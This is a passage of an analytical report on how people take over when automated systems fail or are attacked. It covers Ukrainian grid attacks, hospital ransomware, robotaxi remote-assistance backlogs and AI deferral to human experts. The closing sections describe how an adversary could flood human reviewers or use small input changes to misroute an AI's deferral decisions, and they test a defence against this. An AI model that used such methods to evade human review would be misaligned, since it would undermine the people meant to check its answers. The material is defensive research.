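The calculation leaves out the time it takes to decide what is safe to use. Crews can see which lines a storm has brought down, but a substation can look normal after an attack and still contain malicious software. Michael Assante, one of the SANS investigators, asked E&E News how a utility would bring its system back if it no longer trusted its own substations and devices. Staff in Ukraine mostly avoided this problem by working without the devices, but a utility that can't do that has to decide which ones are safe before it can restore its system.

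Some evidence points the other way. A review by American regulators, published in January 2016, found that all nine participating utilities had detailed plans for recovering from a widespread blackout, though it also discussed at length how to improve them. Cris Thomas of the security company Tenable thought the whole discussion was misdirected, and told E&E News that pursuing manual operation at the expense of better digital security would be "a step backward". That criticism would be fair if a utility practised manual work and neglected its computers. However, the Ukrainian companies had firewalls, antivirus software and access controls, according to Lee and Conway, and still needed the crews.

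This evidence doesn't show how a large, highly automated utility would perform, because the warnings are expert opinions and the Ukrainian companies were a different kind of organisation.

### Kyiv, December 2016

Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, malicious software opened the breakers at a large transmission substation north of Kyiv owned by the national grid company, Ukrenergo. This cut off about a fifth of the capital's electricity consumption at the time, according to CCDCOE's *Industroyer*, an entry in a legal database run by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. Staff restored power in a little over an hour (75 minutes, according to Maschmeyer).

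Surprisingly, the 2016 attack caused a shorter blackout than the 2015 one, even though it used software custom-built for attacking power grids and the earlier attackers had worked by hand. Maschmeyer estimates that it also took longer to prepare, at 31 months compared with 19. In 2017, Dragos, an American industrial security company, was among those who thought the attackers were only testing the software.

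In 2019 Dragos revised its account of the attack after its analyst Joe Slowik re-examined the software together with network records from Ukrenergo. Dragos said it had obtained the records from a government body, which it didn't name. *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* (Greenberg, 2019) reports Slowik's conclusion that the attackers had opened breakers and also tried to disable some of the substation's protective relays, which cut the power automatically when the current becomes dangerous.

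Disabling a protective relay in a substation without power has no effect until the power comes back. The attackers had also disabled computers that staff used to monitor the substation, so the staff would have had trouble noticing that the protection was missing. Slowik concluded that the blackout was probably just the first step. Engineers would hurry to restore power by hand, as their colleagues had done in 2015, and without the relays a surge of current could wreck a transformer or a power line and injure people in the substation. Repairs could have taken weeks or months.

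Sergio Caltagirone, then head of threat intelligence at Dragos, summed up the idea for Greenberg: "It's the response that ultimately harms you." If this is right, the 2016 Kyiv attack is the clearest public case of an attack aimed at the human recovery. The attackers had slowed the crews' work in 2015, but this time that work would have caused the damage, and better-drilled crews would have caused it more reliably.

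The damage didn't happen because the attackers made mistakes that left the relays working. The staff may also have restored power faster than the attackers expected. Even without the mistakes, the plan might have failed, because substations usually have several layers of protection. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* quotes Dragos itself as writing that how well the attack would have worked "remains unclear".

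### What the attackers intended

The blackout and the quick restoration are well established, as is the presence of a component for disabling protective relays. The Slovak security company ESET described that component in 2017, when nobody fully understood its purpose. The evidence that the attackers tried to use it, and when, comes from network records that few outsiders can check. The claim that they planned for Ukrainian engineers to destroy their own transformer is an inference. No document or confession confirms it, and Dragos calls it only the "most-likely intention".

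CCDCOE is more cautious. Its entry says that the real purpose "remains unclear" and mentions the possibility of a proof of concept. But for this it relies on what Dragos wrote in 2017 and doesn't discuss the later analysis, so it isn't really an independent second opinion. Dragos had good reason to change its mind, because it had since looked at better evidence. However, it also sells protection against such attacks, so confirmation from somebody else would be useful.

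The trap explanation accounts better than the test explanation for why attackers would remove the protection from a substation that was already dark. Attackers who only wanted to try out the software, or show it off, had no obvious need to do that, although someone testing a new weapon might well run every part of it to see what happened. The attackers may also have had no clear picture of the effect and simply broken whatever they could reach. I am inclined to rank these explanations in that order, but the evidence doesn't exclude any of them.

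It can be hard to tell what even a simple act in an attack was meant to do. Investigators first thought the flood of calls in 2015 was meant to stop customers from telling the company how far the blackout had spread, which would make it an attack on the operators' situation awareness. After reviewing all the evidence, E-ISAC decided the calls were more likely meant to frustrate customers, in which case they would have had little to do with the recovery.

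The political purpose is harder still to establish. Suzanne Spaulding, who led the US government's work on civilian cybersecurity at the time, told README that she had always suspected the 2015 attack was partly a warning to the United States. Others have suggested it was revenge for the sabotage of power lines to Crimea a month earlier, an explanation Maschmeyer considers plausible but unproven. Utilities don't need to know the political motive to prepare for attacks that damage the tools for recovery, as the 2015 attack did.

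### When manual work is a side effect

Ransomware hit the aluminium company Norsk Hydro in March 2019, and the company refused to pay. Its updates at the time show that manual work replaced automation better in some parts of the company than in others. The smelters kept producing at normal rates with more work by hand. The business that presses aluminium into shapes, such as parts for windows and cars, ran at about half its usual output in the first days, and one of its units almost stopped.

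The difference probably has more to do with information than with skill at the machines. A smelter makes much the same metal every day. A plant that makes parts to order needs to know what each customer wants, and that information was on computers nobody could use. The BBC reported that long-retired workers came back to some plants to help run them by hand, but companies can't rely on those workers indefinitely. Norsk Hydro estimated that the attack cost it 550 to 650 million Norwegian kroner in the first half of 2019, so manual operation did not prevent large losses.

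In May 2021, ransomware got into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told a Senate committee that the company shut the pipeline down to contain the attack and keep it from reaching the controls. The shutdown lasted five days and led to panic buying. During the shutdown, Colonial ran one line between North Carolina and Maryland under manual control for a limited time, using fuel already in storage.

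A year later, the American pipeline safety regulator proposed to fine Colonial nearly $1 million, largely over problems that inspectors had found in 2020, before the attack. The regulator alleged that the company had not planned properly for shutting down and restarting the pipeline by hand, and that this had contributed to the disruption. Better plans might not have persuaded the company to keep pumping while it didn't know how far the intruders had got, but a company that has rehearsed manual operation at least has that option when it stops trusting its computers.

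In both cases, the harm depended on the handover to manual control, though neither case suggests that the attackers were aiming at it. The people in charge had to decide during the attack how much they could safely do by hand.

### Recent attacks

In April 2025, intruders opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, in western Norway. Water ran out for about four hours before anyone noticed and stopped it, but the river had plenty of room for the extra water, so there was no damage. The valve was easy to close once someone noticed it was open, so practice at closing valves would not have shortened the delay.

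In December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The attackers damaged control equipment and cut the farms' communications with the grid companies, but the farms kept generating power, according to CERT Polska, Poland's national cybersecurity team. The loss of remote control still left grid operators less able to respond if something else went wrong.

The attacks on Minnesota's water systems in July 2026 tested manual work more directly. Braham's experience looks like a small version of Ukraine's in 2015, with a short interruption followed by a much longer period of extra work. Only two employees were running Braham's plant by hand, so the city would have lost half of its fallback if one had fallen ill.

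Successes like these may be easier to hear about than failures, because a city has more reason to announce that its staff kept the water running than that they didn't know how to run the system by hand. The published cases therefore show that manual operation sometimes works under attack, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

### A defence that can also be a target

Many people in the industry conclude from these cases that practised staff are the best defence. The evidence for this is strong. Ukrainian crews restored power to about 225,000 customers even though the attackers had wrecked the tools for doing it remotely. Staff also kept Norsk Hydro's smelters and Maple Plain's water supply running after attackers compromised the computers. *Thrice Is Nice*, a later presentation on the attacks against Ukraine's grid, calls the attackers' record "mixed" and concludes that operational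 resilience and flexibility are critical.

The other view is that a fallback that works becomes worth attacking. The attackers damaged recovery tools in 2015, and CISA concluded that they did so to interfere with the restoration, which supports this view directly. The attempt on the protective relays in 2016 also supports it, if Dragos is right about the purpose. The timing suggests a link too, since the apparent trap for crews came a year after the crews' success in 2015. But if Maschmeyer is right that the second operation took 31 months to prepare, it began well before the first blackout, so the attackers can't have planned all of it in response to that success.

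Both views can be right, because they concern different attackers. Most of the attackers in these cases wanted money or an outage and showed no sign of having planned for the victim's recovery. Staff who can run a utility's systems by hand are very valuable against such attackers. Both clear attempts to interfere with recovery came from well-resourced attackers whom the US government links to the Russian state, and only the first attempt achieved its apparent aim.

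A utility that might face such attackers needs crews who can also check that the protective equipment works before they restore power. Crews did well to restore power quickly in 2015, but if Slowik's reconstruction is correct, the attackers in Kyiv were counting on a similarly fast response.

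## What happens to patients when hospitals go back to paper?

Accounts of attacks on power grids report the hours without electricity but rarely whether anybody was harmed. Harm can be measured better in hospitals, because they and their insurers record when each patient arrived and whether they survived. Attacks on hospitals are also continuing. In October 2026 a cyberattack led New Mexico's only top-level trauma centre to send ambulances elsewhere, according to EMS1's *Cyberattack forces N.M.'s only Level 1 trauma center to divert ambulances* (2026). A month later, doctors in Guadeloupe postponed operations, suspended some cancer treatments and went back to pen and paper, according to Antoniuk's *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital* (2026).

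Most of the systems that hospitals lose in these attacks are ordinary databases, telephones and monitors without AI. They are relevant to this report because they do work that people used to do, and because researchers have measured what happens to patients when these systems go down.

### What staff do without computers

For *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries and searched Reddit for posts by patients and staff. Hospitals lost patients' records, laboratory results, scans, drug-dispensing systems, pagers and sometimes the monitors that track a baby's heartbeat during labour.

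Staff improvised replacements for what they had lost. Cancer specialists reconstructed chemotherapy doses from memory. Doctors in South Africa sent clinical messages by Gmail and social media, at some risk to patients' privacy. A hospital in Israel that had lost its appointment lists adopted a policy of treating "whoever arrives". According to a Reddit post, nurses on one ward gave patients bells and whistles after the call buttons failed. Laboratories could often still test blood, but results came back late, and staff made more mistakes with the names and case numbers on samples.

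Some attacks disrupt care much less. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* reports that nearly 75 percent of ransomware attacks on American hospitals affected care in some way. But Straw and colleagues argue that criminals increasingly disrupt care on purpose, to press hospitals into paying. If so, these attackers profit from a weak fallback even when they do nothing to weaken it.

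### Deaths among patients already in hospital

A hospital under attack turns ambulances away and cancels appointments, which changes its mix of patients. If more of them die, the attack may be to blame, or the change in patients may be. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) avoids this problem by studying patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, so the attack couldn't have affected who was admitted.

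This creates another problem, because the people in hospital on any given day are sicker than the average admitted patient. Someone who stays three weeks is far more likely to be there on the day of an attack than someone who stays one night. Neprash and colleagues therefore made the same comparison at similar hospitals in the same state that were not attacked. They studied attacks between 2016 and 2021, using records from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65.

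At the comparison hospitals, patients who were there on the date of the attack were 2.77 percentage points more likely to die in hospital than patients whose stay had ended in the previous five weeks. At the attacked hospitals, the gap was 3.95 points. The comparison hospitals show how much of that gap to expect without an attack, and the rest is the estimated effect:

3.95 − 2.77 = 1.18 percentage points

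After adjusting for how ill the patients were and what care they needed, Neprash and colleagues estimated that the attacks raised the death rate by 1.27 percentage points, an increase of about 34 percent over the average of 3.74 percent. The increase was 38 percent when they used hospitals that criminals attacked later as the comparison. Straw and colleagues report that the effect amounts to an estimated 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, or about one a month.

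The method assumes that attackers didn't happen to strike when a hospital's patients were unusually ill. Neprash and colleagues found that death rates, patient numbers and the other characteristics they checked in one week didn't predict an attack in the next. Excluding the two largest attacks lowers the estimate only slightly, to 1.15 points, but makes it less certain.

The size of the effect is uncertain even with all the attacks included. The standard error implies a range of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points, so the true increase in deaths could be anywhere from about 10 percent to more than 50 percent. In an earlier version of the paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, the main estimate was only 0.77 points. That version used a broader group of comparison hospitals, which may explain part of the difference and suggests that the estimate is sensitive to such choices.

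The earlier version also found no rise in deaths within 30 days, which is harder to explain. If an attack kills people who would otherwise have lived, they should appear in that count too. Hospitals without computers may have been slow to move dying patients to a hospice or home, so that more of them died in hospital but no more died overall. Or the 30-day count may include so many unrelated deaths that it hides a real increase. The attacks probably killed some patients, but the 34 to 38 percent increase covers only deaths in hospital.

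### Neighbouring hospitals

Patients who can't go to an attacked hospital go to another one. Neprash and colleagues found that attacked hospitals treated 17 to 24 percent fewer patients in the first week, and that patient numbers returned to normal within three weeks. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that nearby hospitals took in nearly all of the emergency patients who went elsewhere.

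In May 2021, ransomware disrupted four hospitals in San Diego for about four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examines the effect on two nearby emergency departments, whose own computers worked normally throughout, by comparing three four-week periods.

| Two neighbouring emergency departments | Before | During | After |
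|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Arrivals by ambulance | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left before a clinician saw them | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Typical wait for a treatment room | 21 min | 31 min | 23 min |
| Typical time in the department for patients who needed admission | 614 min | 822 min | 680 min |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Typical time from arrival to a brain scan for suspected stroke | 19 min | 18 min | 20 min |

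Stroke patients got their brain scans as quickly as before, even though their number had doubled. The departments seem to have protected their most urgent patients from delays, while others waited longer or gave up waiting.

This design is weaker than Neprash and colleagues' because it has no comparison hospitals. Dameff and colleagues acknowledge that anything else that changed in San Diego that spring could have contributed. Daily visits rose by 33 during the attack and fell by only 12 afterwards, so part of the increase may have had another cause. The jump in ambulance arrivals is more convincing, since most of it disappeared when the attacked hospitals recovered.

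Straw and colleagues describe a study by Pham and colleagues of people whose hearts stopped outside hospital and who went to hospitals near an attacked one. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent. A few hospitals see only a small number of such patients in a month, so a handful of people could account for much of the drop. Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths among patients who were already in neighbouring hospitals. The two results could both be right, because an average over all patients can hide severe harm to the few who need treatment within minutes.

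### Studies that found no harm, or too much

In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread through England's National Health Service. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found about 6 percent fewer admissions at infected hospitals. According to Dameff and colleagues, it found no difference in deaths. Security researchers stopped the attack in less than a day, so the study provides little evidence about hospitals that spend weeks on paper.

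A later study, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, did link WannaCry to deaths, but the link more likely reflects other problems at the hospitals with vulnerable computers. Affected hospitals scored about 7 points higher on a mortality index for 2017. If the index uses the usual scale, where 100 means as many deaths as expected, 7 extra points would be nearly four extra weeks' worth of deaths over the year. For a single week of disruption to cause them all, deaths that week would have had to reach almost five times the normal number, which people would have noticed.

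Studies can also miss harm. Zhao and colleagues compared a trauma centre's results in years with and without a ransomware attack and found no difference in deaths or length of stay, according to Straw and colleagues. But a few bad weeks may barely change a year's average. Staff also usually report medical errors through the computers that the attack has disabled, and some wrote on Reddit that they feared losing their jobs if they reported problems. Nobody can check these anonymous posts, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

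No study has compared an attack on a hospital with an equally disruptive accident. The outage of 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, offers an opportunity to do so. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could assess. They measured which services stopped working but not what happened to patients. Linking their list of hospitals to Medicare records could show whether an accidental outage causes harm similar to that of an attack.

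### Ireland and Romania

The attack on Ireland's public health service, the HSE, shows how long a hospital system can stay in this condition. The main account is PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned. When ransomware struck early on 14 May 2021, the HSE switched off all its computer systems to contain it. Staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, email and most telephones, and turned to pen and paper, mobile phones and fax machines. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, including surgery and radiotherapy.

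The HSE had no list of which clinical systems to restore first, so its technicians couldn't start with the ones that patients needed most. Ireland refused to pay, but after six days the attackers released the key to the files. Even so, fewer than half the servers were usable a month after the attack, and recovery took more than four months. A week into the crisis, the authorities gave doctors, nurses and midwives legal protection, presumably because people who work without records are more likely to make mistakes. PwC also found that staff at every level had gone "above and beyond", which probably limited the harm.

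Some hospital staff have never worked on paper. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes a survey by Zhao and colleagues of surgical residents (doctors in specialist training) at a trauma centre after an attack. The residents were good with the digital systems but struggled with the manual ones, and senior surgeons had to teach them during the emergency. Straw and colleagues found a similar divide among nurses on Reddit, where younger nurses felt that older colleagues, who remembered paper, didn't understand how distressing the change was.

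Romania had the opposite experience in February 2024, when ransomware spread through software that hospitals used for everything from admissions to test results. The authorities told more than 100 hospitals to disconnect from the internet. In the BBC article *How 100 hospitals switched to pen and paper*, Tidy (2026) quotes a Bucharest doctor whose colleagues registered patients offline and asked the laboratory for results on paper. Some doctors said the change was easier because their hospitals had gone digital only recently. Their position resembles that of operators in the first automated plants Bainbridge describes, who could still rely on skills from the manual era. But Romania's hospitals also had recent backups, which reduced the impact, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack hits dozens of Romanian hospitals*. These accounts also don't measure how patients fared.

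### Lost practice and lost information

The residents had trouble because they lacked practice. Rehearsals before the attack could have taught them to write a paper chart or order a test by hand. But many of the other harms come from missing information, such as the contents of records that nobody can open, and practice can't recover it.

Radiotherapy patients receive their total dose in many small sessions, and staff need records of exactly how much each patient has already had. If those records are unavailable, even the most experienced radiographer can't work out the dose by looking at the patient. Waiting for the records is also risky, because a tumour can regrow during a long gap in treatment. *Are you ready for a cyberattack?* describes one department where several patients started treatment two weeks late while staff rebuilt the planning system.

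An attack on a hospital in Dax, France, disabled the system that tracked the sterilisation of surgical instruments. The instruments were fine, but nobody could verify which ones were safe to use, so surgeons had to cancel operations.

Drug allergies involve both problems. Straw and colleagues cite a report that if staff failed to identify an allergy when the patient was admitted, they were unlikely to discover it later on the ward. Say that 20 in every 1,000 patients have an allergy that affects their treatment. Without the computer, doctors remember to ask seven times in ten, and patients know the answer three times in four. These numbers are invented, but with them the doctors would miss

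20 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.75) = 9.5 allergies

Training doctors to ask every time would cut the number of missed allergies to 5. Those 5 patients are unconscious, confused or unaware of their allergy, and only a copy of the record can protect them. But if doctors had a printed list and checked it only 70% of the time, they would still miss 6. The hospital therefore needs both a printed list and doctors who routinely check it.

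No study has divided the measured harm between the two causes, and the evidence is mixed. Clinicians in San Diego said the disruption was worst in the first two weeks, before hospitals had improvised ways to cope, which suggests that preparation would have helped. The earlier version of *Hacked to Pieces?* found that deaths rose less among patients who arrived during the first week of an attack than among those already in hospital. This is consistent with missing information causing much of the harm, because staff could take a new patient's history on paper from the start but lost access to existing patients' notes partway through their treatment. But the hospitals were also sending some ambulances elsewhere, so the new patients may have been less ill.

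Some harm has neither cause. A radiotherapy machine that won't switch on can't treat anyone, however skilled the staff and however complete their notes.

### Losing AI tools

None of these studies measured what happens when a hospital loses its AI tools in an attack. Straw and colleagues list many kinds of lost equipment in their review, but no AI systems.

The effect would probably depend on what the tool did. If software that marks suspicious areas on a scan stops working, the radiologist still has the scan, so the main danger is that the radiologist has become worse at reading it alone or has stopped looking as carefully. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that this can happen, although no attack was involved and the doctors could still see everything the software had seen. If software that decides which scans to read first stops working, an urgent scan may wait behind routine ones,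 however skilled the radiologist is.

Researchers could learn more about how doctors manage without AI from an outage at a company that supplies only the AI than from a ransomware attack, which often makes the scans unavailable along with the software that reads them. They could compare doctors who had relied on the tool for years with doctors who had never used it, while both groups still had their patients' records and images.

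## What happens when many automated systems need human help at once?

A company that runs driverless taxis may have only a few dozen people to help thousands of cars, whereas a hospital that loses its computers still has doctors and nurses on the wards. The taxi company can cope as long as its cars seldom need help at the same time. The same applies to AI systems that refer difficult cases to people and to security software whose alarms people have to investigate. A power cut can leave many machines needing help at once, and an adversary might be able to cause the same problem.

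### A small reserve shared by many machines

A driverless taxi that is unsure what to do can request remote assistance, which is help from a person at a distance. Say that a company has 1,000 taxis and that each needs one minute of help every five hours. These numbers are invented, but they show how few people a company needs on an ordinary day. The average number of people busy at any moment is

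1,000 × 1 minute / 300 minutes ≈ 3.3

Requests come in at random, so sometimes five or six arrive at once. Six people on duty are enough to handle this, since a standard queueing formula predicts that only about one request in seven will have to wait, usually for less than half a minute.

Now say that a power cut puts out the traffic lights and every taxi asks for its minute of help at about the same time. Six people need

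1,000 × 1 minute / 6 ≈ 167 minutes

or about 2 hours 47 minutes to clear the queue, and the average taxi waits for almost an hour and a half. To clear it in ten minutes, the company would need 100 people, about 97 of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

Larger fleets normally need fewer people per taxi because random variations in requests for help even out. A company with 10,000 taxis needs only about 40 people, rather than 60, to keep waits similarly rare. But if all 10,000 taxis ask for help at once, those 40 people need more than four hours to respond. The lower staffing level assumes that the taxis' requests are independent, which they aren't during a power cut, just as the failures of two pumps aren't independent when the pumps share a weakness.

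A company can also reduce the number of requests its staff must answer. If all the requests from the taxis are to confirm whether the lights are out, one person could answer for the whole fleet in a minute or two. This works only if the requests really are the same and somebody notices.

### The San Francisco power cut

The best-documented case involves Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars, a much larger reserve than in the example. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). They answer questions from the cars' software, which can reject their advice, but they don't drive the cars or watch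 them continuously. A message typically takes a quarter of a second or less each way, so a long delay usually means that a car is waiting for a person.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it should go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

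Waymo (2026), a filing to the state regulator, gives a timeline. The first traffic signals went dark at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., requests for human help began to run well above their usual level. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park its cars or return them to the depot.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. More than 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to fetch the cars in the rest. Waymo points out that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, because a car stuck in an ordinary traffic jam can also meet the definition. The count is therefore a poor measure of the backlog.

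The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops rather than cars. According to its account of a March 2026 city hearing, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for police and firefighters trying to report the problem. City officials complained that one response took almost an hour.

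Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the roads immediately, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The company complied, but Lurie wanted it to be more proactive. Waymo describes the suspension as its own response to the conditions, so it's hard to tell how much the call influenced the decision.

It is also hard to tell whether Waymo simply had too few assistants. If 70 assistants had each spent one minute per question, they could have answered one question from each of the 829 cars in about 12 minutes. The delays lasted longer than that, so cars probably sent repeated requests as they reached one dark signal after another, or each answer took more than a minute. Some assistants were presumably also busy with cars in other cities. Waymo hasn't published the number of requests. At the March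 hearing, its representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or what the ratio of remote assistants to cars was, although the company had published its worldwide numbers of assistants and cars two weeks earlier.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, speculates that poor prioritization of requests was another possible cause of the delays. Smith has seen companies in the industry sort and assign requests poorly when there are more than their staff can handle, which can make delays grow faster than the shortage of staff alone would explain. Some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so the order in which assistants freed them may have mattered as much as the speed. Waymo later told the city that it had created a kind of triage system for these problems, which is consistent with Smith's guess but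 doesn't confirm it.

Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, so that staff can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. This is close to the single answer for a whole fleet in the example above. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it had far fewer cars, and was now adapting them to its current size.

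The drawback of this remedy is that a person checks fewer crossings. The cars had crossed thousands of dark signals that day, so the drawback seems worth accepting if they handle them as well as Waymo reports. But marking a blackout helps only with blackouts, and something else may confuse a whole fleet next time. Smith has a more basic objection to cars that wait for an answer in a traffic lane. A Level 4 car should be able to reach a safe state unaided, so a car that needs a person to get it out of the way may be closer to Level 3.

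### Fleets that stopped in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police began to receive reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police suspected a system failure and said that nobody was hurt. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who said that at least 100 cars were affected.

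The main problem for passengers was that help didn't come. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats one passenger's account. The car's screen showed that staff would arrive in about five minutes, but after ten minutes nobody had come. The passenger pressed the emergency button and reached a customer service agent, who said the network had failed. The passenger then got out and walked away. Another passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before traffic police rescued them, according to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site. The commentary also reports several rear-end collisions.

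It attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's central computers, which made the cars stop where they were. This is plausible and matches what the agent told the passenger, but Baidu had not disclosed the cause by early September. If the connection was lost, the problem in Wuhan was different from the one in San Francisco, where Waymo's cars could reach the remote assistants but had to wait for them. More assistants would not have helped cars that couldn't reach anybody.

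A draft of a compulsory Chinese safety standard, completed in June, requires the car to handle the situation with its own systems when communications are unreliable or remote assistance fails. Meanwhile, San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that Chinese authorities suspended their authorisation of robotaxis for several months. Apollo Go returned to some of Wuhan's outer districts in August.

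On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars again got stuck in San Francisco, in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Waymo's statement, relayed in 箫雨's *美国自动驾驶出租车独立日趴窝Waymo回应* (2026), blamed the congestion and unplanned road closures and said that roadside crews had removed the cars. Nobody has reported a surge of questions to remote assistants that night. The shortage was probably of tow crews, who, like remote assistants, are a small group shared by a large fleet.

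As far as is publicly known, these three stoppages were accidents. A fire caused the first, police suspected a fault in the second, in Wuhan, and traffic caused the third. More such events are likely as fleets grow. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) notes that Waymo has expanded to 15 American cities and that its cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared to handle.

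People deliberately interfere with driverless taxis, but the public reports concern single cars. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, describes vandalism that left a Waymo passenger helpless and in serious danger. There seems to be no public report of anyone deliberately overloading a fleet's remote assistants. The accidents suggest that such an overload could do real harm, especially by delaying ambulances and fire engines, but they aren't evidence of how likely an attempt is.

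### AI systems that pass cases to people

Many AI systems that answer questions or examine medical images also rely on a small group of people. The systems handle routine cases and pass others to these people, a decision called deferral. A good deferral rule sends each case to the system or person that will probably do best at an acceptable cost.

Say that a mistake costs 100 units, that a human expert is wrong 5 percent of the time, and that the expert's time costs 10 units per case. The expected cost of asking the expert is then

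0.05 × 100 + 10 = 15

The AI's own answer incurs no loss unless it is wrong, so its expected loss is 100 times its chance of being wrong. The AI should therefore defer whenever it is more than 15 percent likely to be wrong.

This simple rule ignores the delay that each deferred case causes for others in the queue. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) add that delay to the cost of deferring. If a backlog adds 25 units in the example, the total rises to 40, and the AI should keep any case that it is less than 40 percent likely to get wrong. So on busy days, some answers that an expert would otherwise have checked go out unchecked. When the queue is full, the system can't defer at all, and every answer goes out without review.

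This is sensible on ordinary days, because checking everything would cost more than the mistakes it prevented. Saketos and colleagues tested their method on mathematical and medical questions. Taking the queue into account greatly reduced unnecessary costs when experts were slow, but made no difference when they could finish each case before the next arrived.

But the mathematics assumes that cases arrive at random and independently, as staffing calculations for a taxi fleet normally do. It doesn't cover an event that makes many cases difficult at the same time, or an adversary who sends many difficult cases at once. In either situation, the system would check the smallest share of its answers when they were least reliable. It would also learn little from the unchecked answers, because only an expert's review shows whether an answer was right. Saketos and colleagues therefore make their method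 assume the worst about the AI until enough reviews show otherwise.

*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) also deals with limited staff, but it limits how much work each person or model receives over the long run. This makes it better suited to planning for a normal month than for a sudden surge.

### When small changes alter who gets the case

An adversary may also be able to interfere with the deferral rule. Researchers have known for over a decade that small changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make an AI system misidentify it. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, found that small changes to the input can also change who gets the case. Even if the AI and the experts are as good as before, the answers get worse because cases are sent to the wrong one,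 and somebody may receive far more work than planned.

Montreuil and colleagues compared ordinary deferral rules with a defended one on three standard sets of test data:

| Task | Ordinary rule, normal inputs | Ordinary rule, altered inputs | Defended rule, normal inputs | Defended rule, altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying pictures (accuracy) | 72.8% | 17.2% | 67.0% | 49.8% |
| Finding objects in photographs (score, higher is better) | 44.4 | 9.7 | 43.9 | 39.0 |
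| Estimating house prices (error, lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The defence penalises the rule during training if a slight change in the input shifts the rule's preference for one expert over another. The rule therefore learns to make choices that hold for similar inputs as well as the exact ones it was trained on.

For pictures, this protection had a price, since accuracy on normal inputs fell by 5.8 points. Whether that is worth paying depends on how common altered inputs are. If a share q of the inputs has been altered, the two rules are equally accurate when

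72.8(1 − q) + 17.2q = 67.0(1 − q) + 49.8q

which gives q ≈ 0.15. By this measure, the defended rule is better only if more than about 15 percent of inputs are altered, and few systems face attacks on that scale. But average accuracy is the wrong measure if a handful of cases matter much more than the rest, as they might in a hospital. In the other two tests, the defence cost almost nothing and was clearly worth having.

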